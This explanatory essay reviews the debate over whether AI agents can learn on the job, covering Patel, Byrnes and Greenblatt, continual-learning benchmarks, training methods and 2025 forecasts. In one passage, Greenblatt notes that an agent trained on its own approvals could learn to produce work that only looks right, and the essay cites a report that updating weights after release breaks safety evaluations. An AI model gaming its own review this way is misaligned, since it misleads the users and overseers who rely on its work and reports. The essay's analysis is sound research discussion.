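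Existing experiments hardly settle the question either. Several groups have trained transformers on records of other programs learning by RL. Byrnes objects that these studies do not separate learning how to learn from copying a good strategy that the teacher program eventually found. He suggests cutting the records off before the teacher has finished improving and checking whether the imitator improves past that point. Another commenter reported a very small experiment of roughly this kind, in which a recurrent network imitated a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on 50-step records and kept learning until step 100. This shows some learning beyond the length of the training records, but on a toy problem and without a transformer.

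The argument also covers only imitation. Developers now give language models a lot of RL after pretraining, and Byrnes says his essay does not address whether such training could add real continual learning, though he believes it could not. In March he also cited a widespread view among mathematicians that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Models have since solved famous open problems, which weakens that evidence, although a proof can be new without introducing a new framework.

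Most jobs do not require workers to invent new concepts, as developing a new branch of mathematics does. Patel's editors, for example, needed only familiar concepts to learn which moments he finds exciting. Byrnes himself says that agents can do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, by combining what they already know from billions of lines of code. His argument is therefore more convincing for original science than for office work, which agents also do badly.

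### Why companies do not update the weights after every job

If a skill cannot be stored as text, the obvious alternative is to train the model on each day's work. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones because it uses the same weights for many purposes.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, *u* and *v*, both equal to 1. Its old job requires *u* + *v* to equal 2, and a new job requires *u* to equal 3. Training on the new job alone raises *u* to 3 and leaves *v* at 1, so *u* + *v* becomes 4 and the model gets the old job wrong. Setting *u* to 3 and *v* to −1 would satisfy both, and training on examples of both jobs would find those values. Developers commonly prevent this kind of forgetting by mixing old and new data, or by retraining from the beginning on everything, and then release the result as a new version. That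 is practical every few months but far too expensive after every job.

Neural networks may forget less than they appear to when they learn new tasks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* discusses findings that networks keep information about earlier tasks, and that retraining only the output layers restores the old skills fairly easily. It also describes the reverse problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning later tasks. An agent that kept learning on the job would have to avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity.

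Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his research group. The algorithm regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units to random values, so the network always has some fresh capacity. But his group designed it mainly to prevent loss of plasticity, and fresh units do not by themselves protect old skills. Oak Lab aims for a model with a trillion weights, and success in much smaller networks is only weak evidence that the method would work at that size.

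Even without forgetting, a company would have reasons to keep the weights fixed:

- **Evaluation.** Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the present sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying. Safety tests before release apply to the model that customers use only because its weights do not change afterwards.
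- **Cost.** A server saves computation by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once, and it would lose much of that saving if each customer had a separate model. A small set of additional weights for each customer, perhaps a hundredth of the size of the full model, would reduce the problem.
- **Privacy.** If one set of weights learned from every customer, it could reveal one company's information to another.
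- **Bad lessons.** A single job gives the model little evidence about what it did right, and training on a wrong guess would make the error part of the model.

Training on new information also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether models absorb recent news, changes to programming libraries and a user's changing preferences. Besides repeating a new fact, a model has to drop the belief it replaces, combine the fact with older knowledge, and bring it up when a question refers to it only indirectly. Methods that change the weights and methods that look facts up both failed in systematic ways. Current ways of putting new information into the weights don't reliably produce understanding, though Byrnes may be right that understanding has to be in the weights.

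### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay, including the value of learning on the job, but not with the claim that RL is fundamentally different from human learning. In Greenblatt's account, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or by judging the result themselves, and then change what they do. An AI system could similarly finish a job, collect the user's reaction, add its own assessment and use both as the score for an RL update, so no one would need to build an environment for each subtask.

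Greenblatt identified two reasons why this would currently work worse for a model than for a person. The first is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from each experience. People often work out which of their actions caused a problem, so one bad result can teach them something specific that RL needs many attempts to learn.

The second is judging one's own work reliably, even while training rewards the model for work that passes its own review. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and succeeds at 30. If it approves 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, it approves 27 good results and 14 bad ones, so about a third of the work it learns to repeat is bad. That share could grow as training makes the agent better at producing work that only looks right.

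Greenblatt called both deficits differences of degree and said that AI systems and RL methods were improving at both. Asked for evidence about sample efficiency, Greenblatt conceded that there was little public evidence of large recent gains in RL algorithms, and inferred improvement mostly from companies' strong incentive to find such gains and from signs that more capable models learn more from each example. Amodei was similarly optimistic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes him as saying that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He said Anthropic had some evidence for this.

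For Patel's own tasks, Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired work) and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough. A model could even run the process itself, but nobody had built an easy-to-use product for this. Companies had not tried harder because other improvements were cheaper and because agents usually got confused before their failure to learn became a problem. In 2025, software agents could not match people given three hours for a job.

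Later progress in software supports that diagnosis. The best models now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, even though their weights still do not change in use. Companies overcame whatever limited agents to shorter tasks in 2025 without giving them a new way to learn on the job. This is weaker evidence about work like podcast editing, because an editor's brief contains far less of the knowledge needed for the job than a programmer's repository does.

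Learning too slowly can have the same effect as being unable to learn. A new employee might need five corrections to stop making a mistake. An agent that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500, and no manager would give that many. Greenblatt expected companies to compensate by having models practise in many environments, learn from far more data than any person sees, and apply what they learn across every copy. These methods help much less with one customer's preferences, because only that customer can teach them.

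Greenblatt also questioned how quickly learning on the job would lead to superintelligence. A human lifetime takes the equivalent of roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Greenblatt expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, about 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, using no more computation than they do, would become far more capable than any person almost immediately. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned that efficiently. Systems that learn as much as people do from each experience may need much more computation to do so, which would slow the change that Patel describes.

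### How Continual Learning Bench measures learning

Both sides make claims about how much an agent improves between its first task in a job and its tenth. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this improvement because, as Snorkel AI points out, their questions are designed to be independent. Solving one contest problem reveals nothing useful about the next. In *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, what a system learns from one task helps with the next task in the same field.

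| Field | Tasks | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in two Python projects | 19 | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Questions about a shopping database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
| Poker | 120 | The habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which patient traits matter across five studies |
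| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | How fast demand grows for each kind of product |

The database holds Amazon product data and reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments. The researchers made it confusing in the ways that old company databases often are. The column for verified purchases has the name "vrf", and prices are whole cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. For each of the 40 questions, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer after *q* queries earns

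$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing.

For Question 8, an agent has to find the number of verified purchases in electronics. If it remembers the relevant table and column, it needs one query and scores 0.93, but if it starts afresh, it might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database's owners migrate it. They add a new price column for electronics beside the old one, which now holds outdated prices. They also split the dates of musical instrument reviews into separate year and month columns, add the suffix "legacy" to one table, and remove some of that table's rows. Much of what the agent learned is still true, so it should discard only the notes that are out of date.

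To measure gain, the researchers run each system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped before every task. Gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it. To compare fields with different scales, they divide by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

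The bars denote averages over all tasks in a field, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible average reward. If experience raises a system's average from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.15 divided by 0.60, or 25%.

### What the systems learned

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. All twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench do this, and none changes its weights. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window and relies on in-context learning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it rewrote as it went. ACE, which keeps a playbook and revises it after each task, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4, although a full run cost $63, more than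 any other.

The results differ widely between fields, which these averages don't show. The next table gives normalised gains in percent, calculated from the total rewards the researchers report for each field.

| Field | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71 | 65 | 75 | 13 |
| Shopping database | 25 | 44 | 11 | 7 |
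| Radio monitoring | 24 | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Python projects | 23 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Fictional disease | 7 | −13 | 16 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | 0 |

Nearly half of the leading system's average comes from furniture sales, where the agent can also keep files such as sales data and forecasting programs from year to year. The system learned almost nothing in poker and the disease studies. The average of about 25% therefore doesn't show how much learning differs between fields.

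Claude Sonnet 4.6 played poker worse when it kept notes. With no memory, it won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands. With a notepad, it won 115. With the full history in its context window, it did slightly better than with no memory. The opponent changes four times during the game, for example from one that calls every bet to one that bets aggressively. Notes that are right about one opponent are poor advice against the next, which may explain why the notepad hurt the model's results.

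Some agents also give too much weight to their latest result. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided that it had been too optimistic about king-size bed frames in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later, it decided that this forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. It had years of sales data by then, but it relied more on one round of feedback.

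In the disease studies, another agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the current study lacked the information that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included that information, but the agent decided that the 28 groups did not apply and gave them all the same estimate, which earned almost no reward. A similar failure to act on retrieved facts limits agents' memory more generally.

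Learning can also fail when conditions change. The researchers measured how much a system's experience helped on the first task after a change, and how much it helped once the system had some feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most to the first task, while the system with the full history and Claude Code adapted fastest afterwards. ACE carried over almost nothing, as did GPT-5.4 with its full history.

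Nobody could score 100% on this scale, because an agent can't answer a question about an unknown database without any queries. But this explains little of the shortfall. An agent that answered all 40 questions correctly with one query each would have a normalised gain of 92%, measured from the leading system's starting point. The disease studies are harder to judge, because their maximum assumes knowledge of the true causes of survival. Experts who reviewed the tasks considered them learnable, but the researchers have not yet published human scores, so a skilled person might also do badly on the disease studies.

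In late November 2026, the leaderboard on *Continual Learning Bench*'s website had the same twelve systems with somewhat different scores. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Claude Code with the same model tied at 24.1%. The notepad was still at 18.2%, and ACE had fallen to 7.7%. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 had a higher gain than the full history (22.4% against 18.9%) but a lower reward. The researchers' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems is therefore true of reward, but not of gain for every model.

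All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may learn much better. Anthropic's memory experiments borrowed a database task from this benchmark. By the same formula, Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 53% from notes in those experiments, if the highest possible score was 1. Sonnet 4.6 gained only 11% from the notepad on the benchmark's database questions. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but a rise from 11% to about 53% would be hard to explain if there were a fixed limit on what agents can learn through text. It would fit Greenblatt's view that the ability exists and is getting stronger.

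### Other tests of learning from one task to the next

Researchers have since varied the design. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. It tests both memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks. Combining lessons is closer to Byrnes's idea of knowledge that builds on itself than remembering the name of a database column is. *Continual-ARC* (2026) aims to measure how agents acquire skills over a working lifetime, whereas Continual Learning Bench has at most 120 tasks in a sequence.

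*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* makes every task a small machine learning project, in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a final solution on a fixed budget. The researchers record how earlier projects affect the agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result. Unlike a single score, these separate records can show when an agent starts its tenth project with a better program because it saved the last one, but explores new ideas no more wisely than before.

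Memory looks more helpful in *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every model scored higher with any form of memory than with none. But adding a specialised memory system to the scaffold's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, and no system was best for every model. One model did well even without a memory system because it used an ordinary tool to recover rules from earlier sessions, which the other models rarely did. Training could plausibly teach them to do the same, since the difference lies in how the models use their tools.

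The tests above measure learning between tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, instead gave agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked their scores as they worked. The average score closely followed the kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL, with time on the task taking the place of computing power. The curve for Claude Opus 4.8 rises from about 0.30 after one hour to 0.51 after twelve, close to its estimated ceiling of 0.55, so more time would have added little.

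An agent with fixed weights can evidently keep improving for hours when its environment keeps giving it feedback. But the curve does not show how much of the improvement was learning, because an agent that only tried more solutions and kept the best would also produce a curve that rises and then flattens out. Giving the agent a second, related task would help distinguish the two explanations. If it had learned something general from the first task, it should start the second with a higher score, or improve faster, than it would have without the first.

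## Whether memory and learning can themselves be trained

In most agentic RL, the software resets the environment and clears the context window after every rollout. An agent trained this way gains nothing by keeping notes for later tasks, because they are erased before the next one starts. This may be why agents don't improve between the first task in a job and the tenth. If so, memory and learning are skills like any other, and developers could train them by rewarding agents for their results over a series of related tasks. Agents would then be missing a capability because of a gap in their training.

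### Learning to learn

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the skill with a guessing game. An agent plays ten rounds, and in each it has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The answer is always 137 or 793, but nobody tells the agent this. With no other information, the best strategy is to halve the range with every guess, which takes about nine guesses a round, or about 90 in all. If the agent notices the repetition after four rounds and tries those two numbers first from then on, it needs about 45 in all.

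Knowing the two numbers helps only in this game. Learning to learn means acquiring the general habit of looking for and using such patterns. To teach the habit, developers have to change the hidden numbers from one series of rounds to the next. If the answer were 137 or 793 in every series, RL would build those numbers into the weights, and the agent would guess them in any game.

Leading models are unreliable at finding and using hidden patterns. Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last two of which are already old, and all three sometimes failed even when the pattern was simple. In some cases the model didn't look for a pattern. In others, it recognised the pattern but didn't act on it consistently, or relied so heavily on what it had been told about the pattern that it did worse at the task.

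### Credit for later tasks

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained models on chains of related tasks. In their simplest setup, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it by pressing buttons A, B, C and D. Each button moves the agent in one direction. The researchers scramble these directions for every new environment but keep them the same for the four tasks in a chain. After each task, the agent writes a short hint, which the software adds to its instructions for the next one. On the first task, the agent can only guess what each button does. If there are holes on three sides of its starting square, it has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first move.

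Trying out the buttons may ruin the first task, so RL that scored each task separately would discourage it. Chen and colleagues instead give each attempt the average reward from that task to the end of the chain:

$$G_i = \frac{r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_N}{N - i + 1}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for task *i* and *N* is the number of tasks. Suppose one agent fails the first of four tasks while working out what the buttons do, then passes the other three. Another passes the first task by luck and fails the rest. If each task were scored separately, the lucky first attempt would score higher. Under this formula the lucky agent gets 0.25 and the exploring agent gets 0.75, so training makes exploration more likely. Hints also earn credit from the tasks that follow them.

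The researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights like this. Training raised its average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task in a chain, and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. Gain rose from about 12% to 56% on the normalised scale that Continual Learning Bench uses, with the first task as the no-experience baseline. The model's weights did not change during a chain, so the training had taught it to learn from its own notes. But it had little to learn, because four buttons have only 24 possible arrangements and one sentence can record the right one.

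The trained model also did better on larger grids, on chains of eight tasks, and in two domains it had not trained on: a game of discovering which elements combine and a simulated terminal. But in the terminal, it did no better on later tasks in a chain than on earlier ones, probably because those tasks had little in common. The higher scores there show a general improvement, not faster learning. When the agent repeated the same terminal task, its later attempts did score higher.

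A model with 27 billion weights learned harder tasks, such as working out the equation that governs a physical system and finding low-cost routes across a map whose costs it had to discover. Before training, it did worse on later map tasks, when it had its own hints and partial records, than on the first. After training, it did better on the later ones. It also roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a newer flagship model, but the researchers ran that model at low reasoning effort, and it had presumably not been trained on these tasks.

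Related work called meta-RL usually gives the agent several attempts at the same task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* describes training across such attempts, with the agent reflecting on feedback between them. Chen and colleagues point out that these attempts stop when the agent succeeds, so it never has to decide what is worth keeping for a different task.

Mittal and colleagues also trained on chains of different tasks, and found that the gains carried over to new hidden patterns and to environments absent from training. They then let one agent play the first few tasks and gave its full history to another. By varying one agent at a time, they could measure separately how informative the first agent's exploration was and how well the second used the history. Training improved both. Agents also adapted more robustly to new conditions if, during training, they were told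 only whether they had passed each task, not the correct answer. This may be because an agent that always sees the answer has less reason to look for it.

### Sessions that continue from task to task

Romain Froger and colleagues tried the same idea on more realistic work in *No Reset* (2026). They turned GAIA2 and the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro into sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carry over, according to Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old material and errors accumulated.

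The researchers then used RL on whole sequences so that agents could learn how an early action limits what they can do later. This made the agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to types of tasks they had not trained on. Voss does not say how large these effects were, so it is unclear how much of the lost reliability the training recovered.

Keeping earlier material can help. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, each of the five agents reached good solutions sooner on average when its files and notes carried over between projects, and four started from a better position. The effect on final results varied widely between agents and kinds of project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited so much that it nearly caught up with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

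A continuing session accumulates both lessons and mistakes, and either can matter more. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset agents' environments once during long data analyses. The reset helped on tasks where agents had scored low without it and hurt on tasks where they had scored high. Some of this pattern could be chance, because a task with an unluckily low score in the run without a reset would probably have done better in any second run.

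Training on sequences may also teach something simpler than learning. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models without restoring the scene after each task, then had them do four tasks in a row. On the first task, they did about as well as models trained in the usual way. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the version trained in the usual way, and by the fourth its success rate was nearly double that version's. The advantage also appeared in sequences that the models had not practised. These models may simply have got used to starting from the disorder left by a previous task. Froger and colleagues' agents could likewise have become better at ignoring clutter without learning more from earlier tasks. Testing the agents in fresh sessions as well would help to distinguish these explanations, since an agent that only ignores clutter should do no better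 in a continuing session than in a fresh one.

### Practice at keeping notes

Developers can also train memory use within a single long task. *CarryOn* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a separate program manages the context from those that train the acting model to manage its own. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) takes the second approach, with five environments that include office work and website building. When the context window is nearly full, the agent has to write a file describing the state of its task. The software then clears the window and leaves only the file's location. The agent's results then depend on whether it recorded what it needs to continue and opens the file again.

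Practice also matters when researchers compare memory systems, since one system might come out ahead only because the model was already used to it. To avoid this, *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) trained a separate copy of a 9-billion-weight Qwen model for each way of managing context, using the same RL method each time. In several of the tests, the agent sees the question only after it has read the material, so it has to keep information before it knows what will be useful.

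Results on *Continual-ARC* show how much room there is for such training. Each puzzle returns after a gap with a new input, and good notes should let the agent solve it using less of its budget for attempts and demonstrations. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna in three scaffolds. In one, the agent loaded its notes on nearly every return but saved almost none of its budget, because the notes held only general advice. When the agents were told to keep one working program for each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved. The model could therefore write and use helpful notes but seldom did so without being told, which makes this skill a promising target for training.

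### Practice built from an agent's own failures

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that identifies which capabilities an agent lacks and creates practice for each one. The paper defines a capability as one or more actions needed to succeed at some group of tasks. One example is finding the right customer's record before cancelling a flight.

A language model reads a collection of the agent's rollouts and lists the capabilities that seem to matter. It then marks each capability in each rollout as unnecessary, present or lacking. The system compares how often the capability was lacking in failed and in successful rollouts, counting only those that needed it:

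$$\Delta = \text{share lacking}_{\text{failed}} - \text{share lacking}_{\text{successful}}$$

If the agent skipped a necessary check in 50% of failed rollouts and 15% of successful ones, the difference is 35 percentage points. The system keeps a capability if the difference is at least 20 points and the agent lacked it in at least 10% of failed rollouts. This removes weaknesses that are common but do little harm.

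For customer service, the system kept four capabilities: reasoning about structured data, finishing tasks with several parts, checking conditions before acting, and making precise tool calls. The first three came up in all ten repeated analyses and the fourth in eight.

Another model then writes a program that generates practice tasks. Each task uses the same tools as the real job, but success depends mainly on one capability, and a program can check the result. For each capability, RL trains a set of additional weights about 5% of the size of the original model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Finally, the researchers train a small switch that chooses which additional weights to use for each token.

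The table gives success rates in percent on τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, for an older and a newer Qwen model.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| RL directly on the target tasks | 37.8 | 53.7 |
| Descriptions of the capabilities in the prompt | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Practice at one capability | 40.3 | 55.4 |
| Practice at all four | 48.2 | 59.1 |

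For the older model, practice at all four capabilities beat direct training by 10.4 points, or 17 of the benchmark's 164 tasks. It also beat direct training for the newer model, by 5.4 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Direct training was also erratic, with the older model falling back to 35.4% after 3,840 rollouts before ending at 37.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the practice material came from a separate collection, the success rate rose from 26.0% to 41.0% for the older model and from 68.0% to 73.2% for the newer one.

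A developer who had tried only direct training might have taken 37.8% as the model's ceiling. A score for one capability is much easier to learn from than a pass or fail on a whole customer service task, which gives little information about which part went wrong. But the capabilities that TRACE calls missing are mostly weak rather than absent, since the agent already uses them in some rollouts, and they are much narrower than the ability to learn a job.

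TRACE resembles the solution Patel thought would be very hard to build, in which a model invents its own practice problems. Kang and colleagues automated most of the process for work where a program can compare the final database with the correct one. Patel's podcast has no such database, and TRACE depends on the difference between successful and failed rollouts, which a system can't calculate if it can't tell them apart.

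### The experiment that would decide most

A reader who replied to Patel asked whether models trained in more environments learn new tasks faster once deployed, without further training. The experiments with up to 1,978 environments don't answer this, because they measured how well agents did on unfamiliar tasks, and an agent can start out better at a task without learning it faster.

An experiment that did answer it could go as follows:

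1. Train copies of one model in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts.
2. For each number of environments, train one copy on separate tasks with a reset after each, and another on chains of ten related tasks.
3. Freeze the weights and give every copy chains of ten tasks in fields that were absent from training.
4. Run each chain once with the agent's notes carried over and once with the notes deleted after every task, and compare the results.

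The software should clear the context window between tasks in both runs. *PAST-Bench* (2026) does this so that any improvement has to come from what the agent saved, not from earlier tasks still in context.

Barnett and colleagues expect variety itself to teach adaptation, so they should predict that the benefit of notes grows with the number of environments, even in copies trained on separate tasks. If the benefit grows only in copies trained on chains, present training lacks something that a different kind of training can supply. If it stays near zero in both, the missing-capability explanation will have passed a test that it could easily have failed. The new fields should include some lessons that fit in a sentence, such as the meaning of a database column, and some that people learn mainly by practice, such as an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys, because the results could well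 differ between the two kinds.

The test would need roughly 400 chains per copy to detect a 10-point difference between two copies in how much notes help on the tenth task, if agents succeed about half the time. The comparison combines the errors of four success rates, so even with 400 chains its standard error is about 5 points.

The closest results come from the work on chains. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of their smaller model in one domain and another in two, and reached similar conclusions from both, but that comparison is weak evidence about an increase from 10 to 1,000. Mittal and colleagues found that chains improved learning in environments absent from training. Neither study varied the number of environments widely. Their results support the idea that developers can train learning itself, at least for hidden rules in simple games, but do not show that ordinary training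 in more environments would have the same effect.

### Whether good notes amount to a skill

An agent that has learned to take excellent notes still ends a job with the weights it started with. Defenders of the missing-capability explanation can argue that such an agent has learned only a fixed method for writing and reading text, whereas a person who practises a job changes more deeply. The improvement can also disappear when the text does. In the Continual-ARC experiments, agents did better on returning puzzles when one conversation ran through the whole series, but every compaction or restart erased the gain. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues more generally that an agent should never stop learning if it cannot act perfectly and receives feedback after release.

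The TRACE experiment gives this argument some support. Kang and colleagues put descriptions of the same four capabilities into the agent's instructions and let an automatic method refine the wording. These instructions raised the older model's score by 6.7 points and the newer model's by 3.0, while practice raised them by 15.3 and 9.1. Telling the agent what it did badly helped less than half as much as letting it practise, much as Patel's saxophone comparison would suggest. However, the descriptions were general, and detailed examples might have helped more.

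Text can also store procedures as well as advice. An agent can save a working program that solves a puzzle and run it again without remembering how it was written. The distinction between a note and a skill therefore matters little in practice for any job that an agent can turn into code, though it matters more for judgement that neither the agent nor its user can write down.

For that kind of skill, developers may have to update the weights during use. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on material from the current problem, such as a puzzle's worked examples, before it answers. When developers discard these changes afterwards, as they often do, the next task does not benefit.

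Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for retaining knowledge in continual learning. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026) describes it in more detail. While the model is in use, it keeps new information in short-term memory. During a sleep phase, it stops accepting input and trains this information into its long-term weights, with extra weights added to protect what it already knows. It then generates practice examples, selects some of them and trains on those with RL.

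IT之家 reports that the method beat several alternatives at absorbing facts, understanding long texts and solving contest mathematics. Models that learned new languages one after another lost almost none of their earlier ability. This is good evidence against the view that catastrophic forgetting makes such updates impractical, but weaker evidence that they would work on the job, because most office work has much less clear right answers than translation or factual questions. A company would also still have to test and store the changed weights.

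*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method closer to practising a skill. The model attempts a task, reflects in writing on the feedback and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training builds the correction into the model's lasting behaviour. Running this procedure on an agent's work at the end of each day would be much like Greenblatt's proposal for learning on the job. It would also have the same weakness when only the model itself can judge whether the second attempt succeeded.

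## Forecasts drawn from the two explanations and how they have fared

In 2025, forecasters on both sides put dates on their claims, and the first of those dates is less than a month away. Most of the forecasts come from one exchange. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described what Douglas and Bricken expected, explained why he disagreed, and named the years he would bet on at even odds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research, replied that AI would learn on the job sooner than Patel thought.

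| Forecast from 2025 | Forecaster | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use computers reliably enough to do a person's taxes | Douglas and Bricken | End of 2026 | Very probably missed |
| White-collar tasks are automated even if AI progress stalls | Bricken | 2030 | Untestable, because progress continued |
| AI does a small firm's taxes as well as a competent manager | Patel (even odds) | 2028 | Open |
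| AI learns on the job as well as a person does | Patel (even odds) | 2032 | Open |
| AI learns on the job as well as a person does | Kokotajlo (even odds) | End of 2028 | Open |

### Taxes and video editing

As Patel described Douglas and Bricken's forecast, a user would say "Go do my taxes" and the agent would search emails, shopping orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the form.

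No standard test covers that whole job, so the forecast has to be judged on similar work. In Hong's trial of office tasks, even the newest models fell short of the standard for an employee. Tax work should also be harder for agents than programming, because a forgotten receipt produces no error message. Agents may well manage simple returns, but there is no public evidence that they can do the full job reliably.

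The missed forecast is only limited evidence against the training-gap explanation, since the labs may have spent their effort elsewhere. But Douglas had guessed that one person-month of work would produce an agent that could work through someone's email and tax software. Many people would pay for such an agent, so either the labs passed up a valuable product that would have taken little work, or the job needed far more than a person-month.

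Patel himself gave 2028 as the date for a harder job, doing a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He thought computer use in 2025 was about where language models had been with GPT-2, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. METR's measurements point to a similar date. In 2025 METR found that computer use was about two years behind software, and the best models now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. If the lag hasn't changed, agents should manage week-long computer tasks around the end of 2028, but only at a 50% success rate, which is too low for a business's taxes.

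Patel's example of learning on the job was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but he thought a lot could happen in seven years, since GPT-1 had been new seven years earlier. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, with developers training models further every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real jobs. Models in ordinary use still have fixed weights, so neither forecast has come true, but there is time for both. Patel also predicted that companies would release a broken early version of continual learning well before a good one. Agents that write notes and review them between sessions are arguably that early version.

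### A stall that did not happen

Bricken's claim about white-collar work and Patel's reply were both about what would happen if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. Progress continued, so neither can be judged right or wrong.

The closest real test is to take a model from that time and keep training it on new tasks. Xi and colleagues did this on a small scale, and their results suggest that old models could improve through practice alone, as Bricken supposed. But they used only a handful of simulated environments, which cover far less than the work of a profession.

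### Freelance projects

The largest change in the record is on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the percentage of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at first scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

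Some of this jump may come from the all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose each project has 20 requirements and the client rejects the work if any are missing. An agent that meets each requirement about 83% of the time would complete 2.5% of projects, and one that meets each just under 96% of the time would complete 41%. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore produce a large jump in completed projects, even if the agent has gained no new ability.

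Freelance projects also require little learning on the job. A client's brief has to make sense to a stranger, so a project is more like an employee's first week than their sixth month. Still, the rise counts against one expectation Patel described in 2025, that without progress in continual learning, more data would leave white-collar work in much the same position. Agents now complete many more paid projects with weights that stay fixed throughout, although they have also become better at using notes.

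### Time horizons since January

Software forecasts turned out too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with 15 hours as a low guess and 40 as a high one. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why Cotra abandoned that forecast a month later. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

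The November figure of about a working week is close to Cotra's high guess from January and well below the one from February. The comparison is rough, because METR's older suite was unreliable for tasks that long and the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues adds that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

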